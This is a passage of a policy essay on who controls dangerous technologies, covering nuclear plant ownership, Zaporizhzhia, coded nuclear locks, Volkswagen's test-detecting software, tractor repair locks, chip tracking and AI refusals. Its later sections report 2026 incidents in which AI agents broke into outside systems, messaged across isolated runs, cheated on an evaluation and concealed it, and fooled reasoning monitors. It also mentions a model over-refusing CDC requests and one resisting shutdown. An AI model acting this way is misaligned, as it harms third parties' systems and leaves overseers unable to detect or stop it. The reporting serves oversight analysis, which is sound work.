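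But if the same reactor is due to close in a month, the owner can lose at most about $18 million of earnings. The repair is then worth only about $365,000, and the owner skips it. Hausman names plants facing imminent closure as an exception to her result.

Owners also have a weak incentive to prevent very rare disasters. A repair that reduces the chance of a $200 billion accident by one in 100,000 is worth $2 million to society. If bankruptcy and legal limits on liability mean that the owner can lose at most $3 billion, the repair is worth only $30,000 to the owner. Competition encourages owners to prevent the frequent faults that interrupt production, which researchers can also count. It does much less to prevent catastrophes, which are too rare for researchers to compare one group of owners with another.

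In 2001 the NRC wanted Davis-Besse, an Ohio reactor still under utility ownership, shut down by the end of the year and inspected for cracks. Its owner persuaded the agency to wait until February. Workers then discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless lining to hold back the pressure. The plant stayed shut for two years. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the company expense had strongly influenced the agency's decision to wait. The corrosion had not caused any emergency shutdowns, so counting initiating events would not have revealed it.

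Davis-Besse also illustrates why the regulator matters to any argument from profit. Poor maintenance is expensive partly because the NRC can keep a plant closed. Hausman warns that her result might not hold under weaker safety rules. The American sales are evidence about reactors that changed hands under a strong inspector, and may be a poor guide to a country without one.

### Keeping foreign owners out

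American companies could freely buy reactors only from other Americans and mostly only for themselves. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may not license a reactor to anyone it has reason to believe is "owned, controlled, or dominated" by a foreigner, a foreign company or a foreign government. Besides legal title, the NRC considers whether a foreign interest has the power to decide matters affecting the plant's management or operation, even if it has never used that power. A foreign investor can reduce the concern by, for example, leaving safety and security decisions to American citizens.

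The rule counted against Électricité de France (EDF) even though few companies in the world had more experience of running reactors. EDF is controlled by the French state and runs more than 50 reactors at home. It was allowed to hold 49.99 per cent of a company that owned several American reactors. But when its American partner pulled out of a plan to build a new one in Maryland, EDF became the project's only owner, and in 2012 a licensing board refused the licence. EDF has run Britain's nuclear power stations since 2009, under a British regulator and without a serious accident.

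The NRC has long interpreted the rule mainly as a protection for national security. A hostile government that owned a reactor could learn its weaknesses, divert its fuel or shut it down in a crisis. A study of emergency shutdowns does not measure these risks, so Hausman's results do not contradict the rule. They do not support it either, because the rule permitted the buyers she studied.

Congress loosened the rule in the ADVANCE Act of 2024. The ban no longer applies automatically to owners from India or from most members of the OECD, a group of mainly wealthy democracies, so EDF could now apply again. The NRC must still find that a licence would not endanger national security or public health and safety. Congress still assumed that an owner's identity can matter, but it now distinguishes between friendly and unfriendly countries instead of banning nearly all foreigners.

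### Zaporizhzhia

Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in early March 2022, and all six reactors have been off for more than four years. They are in *cold shutdown*, with no chain reaction and the coolant well below boiling point. Radioactive decay now produces well under a megawatt of heat in each core, compared with about 200 megawatts just after shutdown from full power.

Both countries have a regulator that considers itself responsible for the plant. The Russian one, Rostekhnadzor, issued ten-year operating licences for the first reactor in December 2025 and the second in February 2026. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's Russian-language report *Zaporizhzhia plant receives licence to operate unit 6* (2026) describes a third licence, for unit 6, which runs until October 2036. According to World Nuclear News' *Russian regulator considers licence for Zaporizhzhia unit 3* (2026), the operators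 expect the next in March 2027. Nuclear Engineering International quotes the plant's director saying that all six reactors must be licensed by the beginning of 2028.

The Ministry of Energy of Ukraine (2025) called the first licence "legally null and void", because only Ukraine's regulator has authority over the plant. The IAEA's governing board also does not recognise Russia's attempts to take ownership. For now, the licences change little at the reactors themselves. A licence alone does not permit a restart. In June 2025, the head of Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, agreed with the IAEA's director general that restarting during the fighting would be unwise.

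The dispute has affected the staff more directly. The Kyiv Independent's *Loss of specialists at occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant 'not a major issue'* (2026) reports that, according to Energoatom, the Ukrainian company that used to run the plant, the number of licensed specialists there has fallen from 159 before the invasion to 22 now. Energoatom also accuses Russia of detaining and torturing employees, and says the police beat at least one to death after he refused to cooperate. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, replied that the plant is "adequately staffed, considering it is in cold shutdown."

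These two judgements conflict less than they appear to, because whether the plant is short of qualified operators depends partly on which country's qualifications are recognised. In the summer of 2025, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2025), inspectors saw at least three authorised people in each of the six control rooms. That level of staffing requires 18 people at a time, or 72 across four shifts. Twenty-two specialists could not fill those posts, so many of the people at the controls presumably have authorisation only from Russia. The IAEA could not settle whether there is a shortage by talking to staff, because security personnel sometimes prevented staff from speaking openly.

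Spare parts now come through Russia. In 2025 the plant postponed the annual maintenance of its emergency diesel generators, reportedly because certain parts took a long time to buy. IAEA inspectors could not check how serious the shortage was because the plant had kept them out of its central warehouse since July 2024. All the generators they saw tested started on time.

The plant has often had to rely on those generators. Ten power lines connected it to the grid before the war, but Rostampour (2026), in *Outages Rising at Zaporizhzhia Power Plant*, counts only one in use. The plant lost all outside power for the ninth time in July 2025 and for the 28th time on 25 November 2026. These losses occurred about once every four and a half months during the war up to July 2025, and more than once a month since.

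World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) describes how the staff coped with the latest outage. Four generators started automatically, and the staff later turned two of them off to save fuel. They stopped heating the site, although it was below freezing. They also switched off the pumps that remove heat from the reactors, let the coolant warm up within its limits, and planned to restart the pumps from time to time. The staff can keep operational control with very little fuel to spare because the cores produce so little heat. The same measures would not work at a reactor that had just shut down from full power.

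The outage ended after eleven days, on 5 December, when the two armies observed a local ceasefire so that crews could repair the line. World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia's external power supply restored* (2026) notes that it was the ninth such ceasefire. An earlier outage, from 20 August to 7 September, nearly exhausted the plant's diesel. Ukrainian technicians repaired the line that time, and the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 7* (2026) thanks Ukraine for making it possible to refill the plant's tanks. Ukraine is trying to get the plant back, but it has good reason to help supply it in the meantime, because an accident would contaminate Ukrainian land whoever was in charge.

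Fighting caused most of these outages, and a plant on the front line would have suffered from shelling even if nobody disputed its ownership. Ukraine's three other working nuclear power stations offer a rough comparison. In the summer of 2025 their nine reactors were producing electricity, with enough qualified staff and working safety systems, under the same Ukrainian owner and regulator as before the war. But none of these stations is on the front line, and the comparison has the weakness that difference-in-differences is meant to avoid, because they differ from the front-line plant in much more than who controls them.

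The dispute has a clearer effect on inspection. The IAEA recognises only Ukraine's regulator, which has no official contact with the plant and no longer receives its radiation readings online. Rostekhnadzor can enter the plant, but it belongs to the government that seized the plant. The IAEA has experts on site who report publicly, but they cannot order repairs, and Russian troops keep them out of parts of the turbine halls. In the summer of 2025, all but four of the radiation monitors around the plant were sending data. Rostampour reports that by July 2026 more than two-thirds appeared to have stopped because of damage or lack of power.

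No radiation has escaped and no reactor has lost its cooling. Keeping the reactors off has been the most important safety measure, and so far both governments have accepted it. Ukraine wants every reactor to stay in cold shutdown until it regains the plant, but Rosatom says it aims to prepare them all to generate electricity.

A restart would need far more water than the plant has now. The destruction of the Kakhovka dam in June 2023 drained the reservoir that supplied it, and 13 wells now provide up to 300 cubic metres an hour, enough for reactors in cold shutdown. World Nuclear News' *Russian regulator issues operating licence for second Zaporizhzhia unit* quotes Rosatom's plan for a floating pumping station with a capacity of up to 80,000 cubic metres an hour, more than 260 times the wells' output. The IAEA expects the Russian licences to require a solution to the water and power problems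 before any restart. Rostekhnadzor would then decide whether Rosatom had solved them, and Ukraine's regulator would have no practical way to stop a restart it thought unsafe.

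## Can limits on the user be built into the machine?

A rule about who may use a machine normally depends on people willing to follow or enforce it, and Ukraine's regulator has no such people at Zaporizhzhia. Engineers can reduce that dependence by building the rule into the machine, which then won't work without the right code or for a prohibited purpose. Someone still has to write the rule and decide who gets the code.

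### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

In 1960 members of a US congressional committee toured NATO bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. They saw allied fighter planes ready for take-off with American nuclear bombs attached. The bombs were legally in American custody. At one base, Agnew recalled, that custody consisted of a young American sentry with a rifle, who could hardly have stopped the pilots from leaving.

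A nuclear weapon is supposed to work every time the president orders its use, and never otherwise. Weapon designers call this the always/never problem, because a safeguard that helps with one demand often makes the other harder to meet. Suppose that firing a weapon takes two officers, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of acting without orders and a 5 per cent chance of failing to act when ordered. (These numbers are invented.) If the officers behave independently, the chance of an unauthorised firing is

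0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

a hundred times lower than with one officer. But the chance that an authorised firing fails is

1 − 0.95² ≈ 0.098,

almost twice what it was.

A *permissive action link*, a coded lock used on American nuclear weapons, blocks the weapon's arming system until someone enters the right code. Later versions disable the weapon after a few wrong attempts. A thief who guesses at a six-digit code and gets five attempts has a 5 in 1,000,000 chance of success. Designers also put the lock deep inside the weapon, so anyone trying to bypass it would have to take much of the weapon apart. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for the American weapons in NATO's forces.

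Military command centres, rather than crews, hold the codes and send them out with an order to fire. The president carries a card that proves his or her identity to those centres, but the card doesn't unlock anything. The lock therefore takes control away from crews, allies and thieves and gives it to whoever runs the command system.

Those people can also decide how much the lock restricts the user. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Air Force kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 because it worried more about missiles failing to launch when ordered than about an unauthorized launch. The Air Force denies this. Britain openly made a similar choice for its Trident submarines, whose crews can fire without a code from ashore, even if an attack has destroyed the government.

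When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads in Ukraine. Ukraine's parliament claimed ownership of them in 1993, but Moscow had the codes to their locks. Ukrainian engineers might eventually have replaced the locks, but Ukraine instead gave up the warheads, the last of them in 1996, in return for money, reactor fuel and security assurances. The codes were only one of its reasons, but because Russia held them, Ukraine could not have used the warheads right away, whichever country had the better legal claim to them.

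A lock can't check whether the person at the top should be giving the order. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch Minuteman missiles, asked how he could know that an order had come from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him. A valid code would have shown Hering that the order came through the proper channels, but not that the president was sane.

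### Volkswagen's two settings

People restrained by a nuclear lock at least know it is there, but Volkswagen built a rule into its diesel cars that neither the owners nor the regulators knew about.

Diesel engines run lean, so a three-way catalytic converter can't remove their nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen used two other systems in the United States. One trapped the nitrogen oxides and needed bursts of extra fuel to clean itself. The other sprayed a urea solution into the exhaust, and somebody had to refill the tank. Running either system at full strength would have made the cars more expensive or less convenient to use.

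From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen's engine software ran the emissions controls properly during official tests and cut them back on the road. In an official emissions test, a car drives on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds, and nobody turns the steering wheel. The software detected a test by comparing the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the running time and the air pressure with what a test would produce.

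In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published measurements they had made with portable equipment on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile. Over 11,500 miles, the EPA's figure for a typical year, a car at the limit emits

0.07 × 11,500 ≈ 800 grams,

so the Jetta would have emitted between 12 and 28 kilograms. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and the affair has cost the company more than €30 billion.

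The engines stayed under excellent operational control throughout, because their control loops held the targets Volkswagen had set. Regulators had the authority to limit emissions, but in practice the limit applied only during their tests. They regained control by measuring the cars under conditions the software did not recognise as a test, and by using their power to keep new models off the market. The owners never controlled the settings, although they had paid for the cars.

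### Tractors that need the maker's software

Software locks on tractors limit the repairs that farmers can do themselves. When a farmer replaces certain electronic parts, the tractor's computer won't accept them until someone connects a laptop with the manufacturer's software. Deere & Company, the American maker of John Deere tractors, gave the full version of that software only to its authorised dealers, so farmers had to wait for a dealer even if a combine broke down with only a few dry days left for the harvest.

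A farmer who buys a tractor owns it, but the law treats its software differently. In 2015 Deere told the US Copyright Office that a buyer receives "an implied license for the life of the vehicle" to operate it. That year the office let owners bypass the software locks on their own vehicles for repairs, but it did not let anyone sell them the tools to do so, which most farmers would have needed.

Manufacturers reply that people with full access could disable safety features and emissions controls. Some owners do remove emissions controls, but manufacturers can disable them too, as Volkswagen did. Remote locks also help against theft. In 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a Deere dealer in Melitopol, in occupied Ukraine, and moved some of it to Chechnya. The dealer's staff locked the machines remotely. A dealer could use the same power to lock a machine during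 a dispute with its rightful owner.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, sued Deere in January 2025 together with Illinois and Minnesota, and three more states joined them. Deere called the suit baseless and said it couldn't monopolise repairs because it doesn't do them. The company settled in July 2026. As Raza (2026) reports in *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment*, the order requires Deere to make diagnostic and repair tools available to owners and independent repair shops, and forbids dealers from retaliating against people who use them. Deere must also accept ten years of oversight and pay the five states $1 million for their costs. The order then went to a federal judge for approval. Deere had agreed in April to pay farmers $99 million to settle a separate class action.

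*Deere Settlement Is a Win for the Right to Repair* (Lipton, 2026) reports that advocates welcomed the order, but also that there were questions about why the Trump administration had not taken the case to trial. Because the case was settled, no court has ruled on whether the locks broke the law, and the settlement does not bind other manufacturers. Deere still writes the software. The order gives farmers access to the tools for opening the locks and relies on the FTC and the states to make sure future tools still work.

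### Chips that report their location

The US government restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers can buy chips in a permitted country and ship them on. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to check that exported chips are still where they should be. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections of data centres, statements from the companies that run them, and signals from the chips themselves.

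A location signal can work by timing. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets its answer after 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within

1,200/2 = 600 kilometres.

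A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 25 milliseconds to answer a query from there. A smuggler can delay the answer but can't speed it up, so a fast answer is good evidence that the chip is nearby, as long as its key has stayed inside it. A slow answer may only mean that the network is congested. If no answer comes, the chip may be in China, in a warehouse or broken, and someone has to check in person.

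The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include the chip designer Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could of course meet the requirements. Nvidia has not confirmed this, and Foster says its staff put nothing in writing.

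The bill may not require signals. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version a House committee passed in March would let the Commerce Department choose to rely on inspections alone. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits. A company that knows when an auditor is coming can borrow chips for the day, so inspections need to be random or at very short notice. The department would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement. In November, senators were considering adding this bill and two others on chip security to the annual defence bill, whose final text was due in December.

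A location check gives the American government some deployment control over chips that foreign companies own. It does not show who is using the chips, since a company in Shanghai can rent computing time on chips in Malaysia over the internet. The bill's basic check also does not stop a smuggled chip from working. A chip that shut itself down outside permitted countries would be closer to a nuclear lock, and foreign buyers would have more reason to fear it. In 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged tracking and shutdown features in a chip sold in China. Nvidia said its chips had no such features and should not have them, partly because hackers could exploit them.

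### Refusals trained into AI models

Developers of AI models can restrict use more directly than chip designers can, because a model processes the user's request. They can train the model to refuse certain requests, run separate software that monitors for misuse, and make customers agree to a usage policy. Anthropic does all three with the commercial version of its model Claude.

Anthropic intends one of its limits to apply to everyone, including itself. The constitution it publishes for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, says that Claude should never help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate power over society. Anthropic's reasoning resembles the argument about AI-enabled coups, and the company wants Claude to refuse to help, as soldiers and officials can. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude is supposed to consider whether someone is gaining it by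 a fair process, whether courts or elections can still check it, and whether they are acting openly.

This rule is harder to build than a coded lock. A code is right or wrong, while training only makes some responses more likely than others. Suppose a model refuses a certain kind of request 99.9 per cent of the time. If someone tries 1,000 times and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

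1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

A company that runs the model on its own computers can notice a user's attempts to get around the model's limits and close the account, much as a nuclear lock disables the weapon after a few wrong codes. A coup would also take many steps, and a model that helped with one step might refuse the next.

These protections are much weaker once a developer publishes the model's weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't watch for misuse or close an account. They can also train it further, and researchers have repeatedly found that fairly little extra training can remove a model's refusals. Making the model disable itself after failed attempts would not help, because the user can keep a spare copy. Some researchers are trying to make refusals harder to remove, but if their methods fail, the developer can't recall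 weights it has already published.

A trained refusal can also block legitimate users. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC has good reason to ask about dangerous diseases, but the model had no code it could check to confirm who was asking. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. It now supplies national security agencies with separate models called Claude Gov. Anthropic's constitution covers its general models, and the company says some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

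Anthropic decides what those exceptions are, and it could rewrite the rule against seizing power and train a new model without it. Publishing the rule helps outsiders notice such a change, but only if the model's behaviour matches the text. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic changed course in June 2026 after critics said it had quietly downgraded certain requests sent to its most capable model. Users who get a worse answer without being told are in a similar position to Volkswagen's regulators, who did not know to look for a second setting.

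### Anthropic and the defence department

In 2025 the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, objected to limits that Anthropic had written into its contracts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Their terms allowed some uses that ordinary customers' terms did not, including offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the department asked to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two bans.

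Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the department a different reason for each limit. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. He also argued that AI enables surveillance that existing laws were not written to address. The department could have tested Claude's reliability, but the surveillance argument is about what a government should be allowed to do, which no test of Claude could settle.

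Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree. He said that if it refused, he would either declare it a risk to the military's supply chain or use emergency powers to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and told military contractors to stop doing business with it.

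The two restrictions were not built into the machine. Judge Rita Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not enforce them technically and could not see what the department asked Claude. Once the department had a model, Anthropic could not alter it or shut it down. The restrictions therefore resembled the shipowner's ban on hazardous cargo in the leasing example, except that the shipowner had a crew on board who could notice a breach, while Anthropic might never have found out about one.

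The government had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but in court it largely dropped this claim and relied instead on a worry about later versions. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes a government lawyer who told judges in May that the software could contain restrictions "that the government isn't aware of". According to Courthouse News, Anthropic's lawyer replied that the department could decline to buy new models if it didn't trust its own tests.

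This worry has some basis, since the software in Volkswagen's engines detected tests, passed them and behaved differently afterwards. But the department already tested each new model before using it, and Lin found nothing in the record to explain why those tests were inadequate. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She set aside the supply chain designation and blocked the wider bans.

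Hegseth had made a second designation under a different law, and only the federal appeals court in Washington could review it. On 25 September that court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes much of the opinion. The law that Lin applied concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage a system, but the appeals court read the second law as covering anyone who may manipulate a product to deny its use, whatever their motive. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority also took seriously Hegseth's fear that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation.

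The majority was right that training gives a developer lasting influence over its customers. A buyer who needs the newest version has to accept whatever the developer has trained into it, as a farmer has to accept Deere's next software update. But every company that sells AI models has this influence, so it can't explain why Anthropic in particular was a risk. Anthropic was different because it had stated its limits openly and refused to drop them. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law covered deception and sabotage, not a contractor's honest enforcement of restrictions the government disliked. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

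Supporters of the government treat the dispute as a question of authority. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates uncertainty for the people who depend on its product when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that "operational control" belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Blanche used the phrase in its military sense, a commander's authority over what forces do, which is a form of deployment control. The department already had that authority over its own forces and could have bought a different model, but it wanted Anthropic's model without the company's conditions.

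Replacing those conditions with "all lawful uses" would leave Congress and the courts to set the limits. They have a better claim than a company to decide how the military may act, but the change would not address Amodei's point that the law on surveillance is out of date. The department would also be the first to judge whether a secret use was lawful, and no supplier could object.

For now, the department may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, but Lin's ruling bars the wider bans. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel's ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would agree because it had reversed similar rulings in three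 major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

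## Frontier AI: a system that cannot be stopped, or nobody placed to stop it?

Anthropic and the defence department fought over what the department could do with a finished model. Neither had to ask who could stop an AI company from training or testing one. Many people began to ask that in 2026, when AI agents under test at several companies broke into outsiders' computers.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes technical control from institutional control. Technical control concerns whether people are able to watch, limit or stop an AI system. Institutional control concerns whether particular people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that someone should do so. Technical control is close to operational control. Institutional control requires more than deployment control, which is only authority. For example, a director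 who has the authority to cancel a release but hears about the danger a week too late has deployment control but not institutional control.

Even a working off switch is useless if everyone who could use it waits for somebody else to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues focus on those potential users. They argue that people give control away "one delegation at a time" rather than having AI take it from them.

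### Three questions and fifty precedents

They want every company that builds or uses frontier AI to answer three questions in public. Who inside the company can stop a system, and who answers for letting it go ahead? Who outside checks that decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it? An answer counts only if it includes a named person, a date, and a number that others can measure, and describes a stop that somebody has used or tested. A company that has never stopped a system should say so.

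These questions are useful whatever one thinks of the rest of the paper, because a company can't answer them with a statement of principles. The evidence that answering them would make anyone safer is weaker, and consists largely of fifty older mechanisms for ensuring that someone can refuse or stop something. For example, ships suspected of carrying plague had to wait outside the harbour for forty days, any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord that stops production, and stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall by an amount set in advance. Rosenbacke and colleagues match each mechanism to their questions and report that almost all of them began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. They conclude that one AI company could usefully start alone by publishing its answers.

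The list can't support that conclusion. They picked the 50 examples to illustrate a principle, and they say the examples are not evidence that such arrangements would work for AI. The list would look the same whether 50 of 60 such rules had lasted or 50 of 5,000. Many of the 50 were not voluntary either. Carmakers recall faulty cars and companies publish their accounts because legislatures made them, and a legislature, unlike a company with competitors, can act alone.

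Some entries are also weaker evidence than they seem. For centuries a church official, the devil's advocate, argued against each candidate for sainthood. Pope John Paul II stripped the office of its power in 1983 and then canonised more saints than any pope before him. But he also halved the number of miracles a candidate needed, so we can't tell from the number of saints how much weakening the office mattered.

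Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind. The paper's best evidence is about time and comes from OpenAI.

### Which control failed in 2026

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up, reports further actions by the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. Between May and July 2026, they exchanged messages between runs that OpenAI meant to keep apart, cheated on an evaluation and tried to conceal it, and also broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems. Nobody directed the individual steps. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two employees of that testing organisation and a contractor from Redwood Research, describes a days-long attack that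 the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board.

Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but according to Rosenbacke and colleagues nobody understood its significance until an audit in July. At one point OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents were using and wiped their message board. The agents made another message board within days of the tests restarting.

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched its own records. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic reports four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems. In each test, the model had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up, which an outside partner had built, gave it access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)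 distinguishes these cases from a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, which had connected the model to the internet on purpose.

| | In the model | In the test set-up | In the chain of decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents | They cheated and concealed it | Network restrictions had gaps, and separate runs could exchange messages | Engineers saw signs in May that nobody understood until July |
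| Anthropic's four incidents | Models explained away signs that their targets were real, or attacked without checking whether they were allowed to | The internet was open, and the instructions did not say which systems were off limits | Anthropic found the cases only after OpenAI's disclosure, the earliest about seven months late |
| The British institute's test | Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online | The model ran without its usual cyber safeguards | The institute chose to allow internet access |

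The model and test failures are failures of operational control, while the delays at OpenAI and Anthropic are failures of institutional control. Both companies owned their models and had full authority to stop the tests, but the people with that authority did not know anything was wrong.

People disagree about which of these failures deserves the most attention. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release for the brief, quotes the panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. He says that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that all three came together that summer. The panel's immediate lesson is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity, but its more serious worry is that current training can give agents goals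 of their own.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reply that this presents a company's misconduct as a technical mystery. On their account, OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and left its rules weak, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They want the law to make companies pay for such failures. They also object to describing an agent's written reasoning as if a person with motives had produced it.

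Both explanations can be true, because if an accident needs three conditions, removing any one of them prevents it. Anthropic believes its own incidents would not have happened if the tests had been sealed off from the internet as intended. But its experiments make it hard to argue that the models played no part in those incidents.

Anthropic's researchers reran the models from chosen points in the records, after changing the evidence the models saw. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Claude Mythos 5 mostly continued even when given clearer evidence that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. An unreleased research model had stopped its attack after recognising that the target was real,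 but in most reruns it continued.

The researchers also built a simulated test containing the same kind of mistake. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 per cent. Because the set-up was the same, the difference came from the models.

Even so, a better model is a poor substitute for a sealed test. The real incidents comprised seven runs. If each of seven independent runs has a 30 per cent chance of a harmful action, the chance of at least one is

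1 − 0.7⁷ ≈ 0.92.

The newer models would cause harm in about two of the seven runs, instead of five or six, but they would very probably still harm somebody's systems. Anthropic is cautious about applying rates from a simulation to the real internet.

Checking is becoming harder for people to do themselves. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed one of the four incidents. A wider one covered about 481 million, and an automatic filter picked out 9.2 million of them for closer review. A person who needed one minute for each would take

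9,200,000/60 ≈ 153,000 hours,

or about 85 years of full-time work. Claude did the reading. Nor can a monitor simply trust what a model writes. Anthropic found that one type, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning kept describing the surroundings as simulated. Anthropic had made a similar mistake. In July it said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it took them for part of the simulation. In September it concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on the model's own account.

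There were warnings of all of this. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* recalls exercises the institute ran in April and June 2025, in which participants dealt with an imaginary loss of control at an AI laboratory. Monitoring and response already lagged well behind what the models could do.

The incidents of 2026 are therefore mainly evidence that nobody was in a position to stop the systems in time. They are weaker evidence that anyone has built a system people cannot stop, because OpenAI stopped its agents once it understood what they were doing. The UN panel rightly adds that this gives no assurance that more capable agents could be stopped. An earlier assessment by the same panel found that some AI systems had resisted attempts to shut them down, according to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw.

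### Who can stop a frontier company?

A chief executive can normally halt a training run or a release. OpenAI and Anthropic each also have a body that is supposed to hold the company to its mission when the mission conflicts with profit.

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, appoints and can replace the directors of the company that builds OpenAI's models. After a restructuring in October 2025 it held only about 26 per cent of the company's shares, so its power comes from special rights rather than its stake. The foundation's safety and security committee can require safety measures, including halting a release. This is strong deployment control on paper, but most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so the committee is hardly independent of the company. Halting a release would also not have contained the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not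 released them. The committee could have demanded better containment if it had known about the traffic.

In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The directors had a legal right to act, which Kapp never had in Berlin, but like him they depended on their staff. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for a tested means of stopping a system. The board's power failed when it was used, though the directors were trying to remove a person, not switch off a model.

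The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its directors. They cannot halt a training run themselves. They would have to persuade or replace the directors, who would then have to instruct or replace the chief executive. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trust therefore influences who holds deployment control, but it would be a slow way to stop an agent that is already running.

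Anthropic also filed documents in 2026 for a planned public sale of shares. In an amended filing of 10 November, it said it had met a threshold in its own safety policy for AI that accelerates AI progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The company both wrote the policy and decided that it had met the threshold. Securities law punishes misleading statements in such a filing, so investors get fairly reliable information. An investor alarmed by that information can decline to buy shares, but this does not stop any of the laboratory's work.

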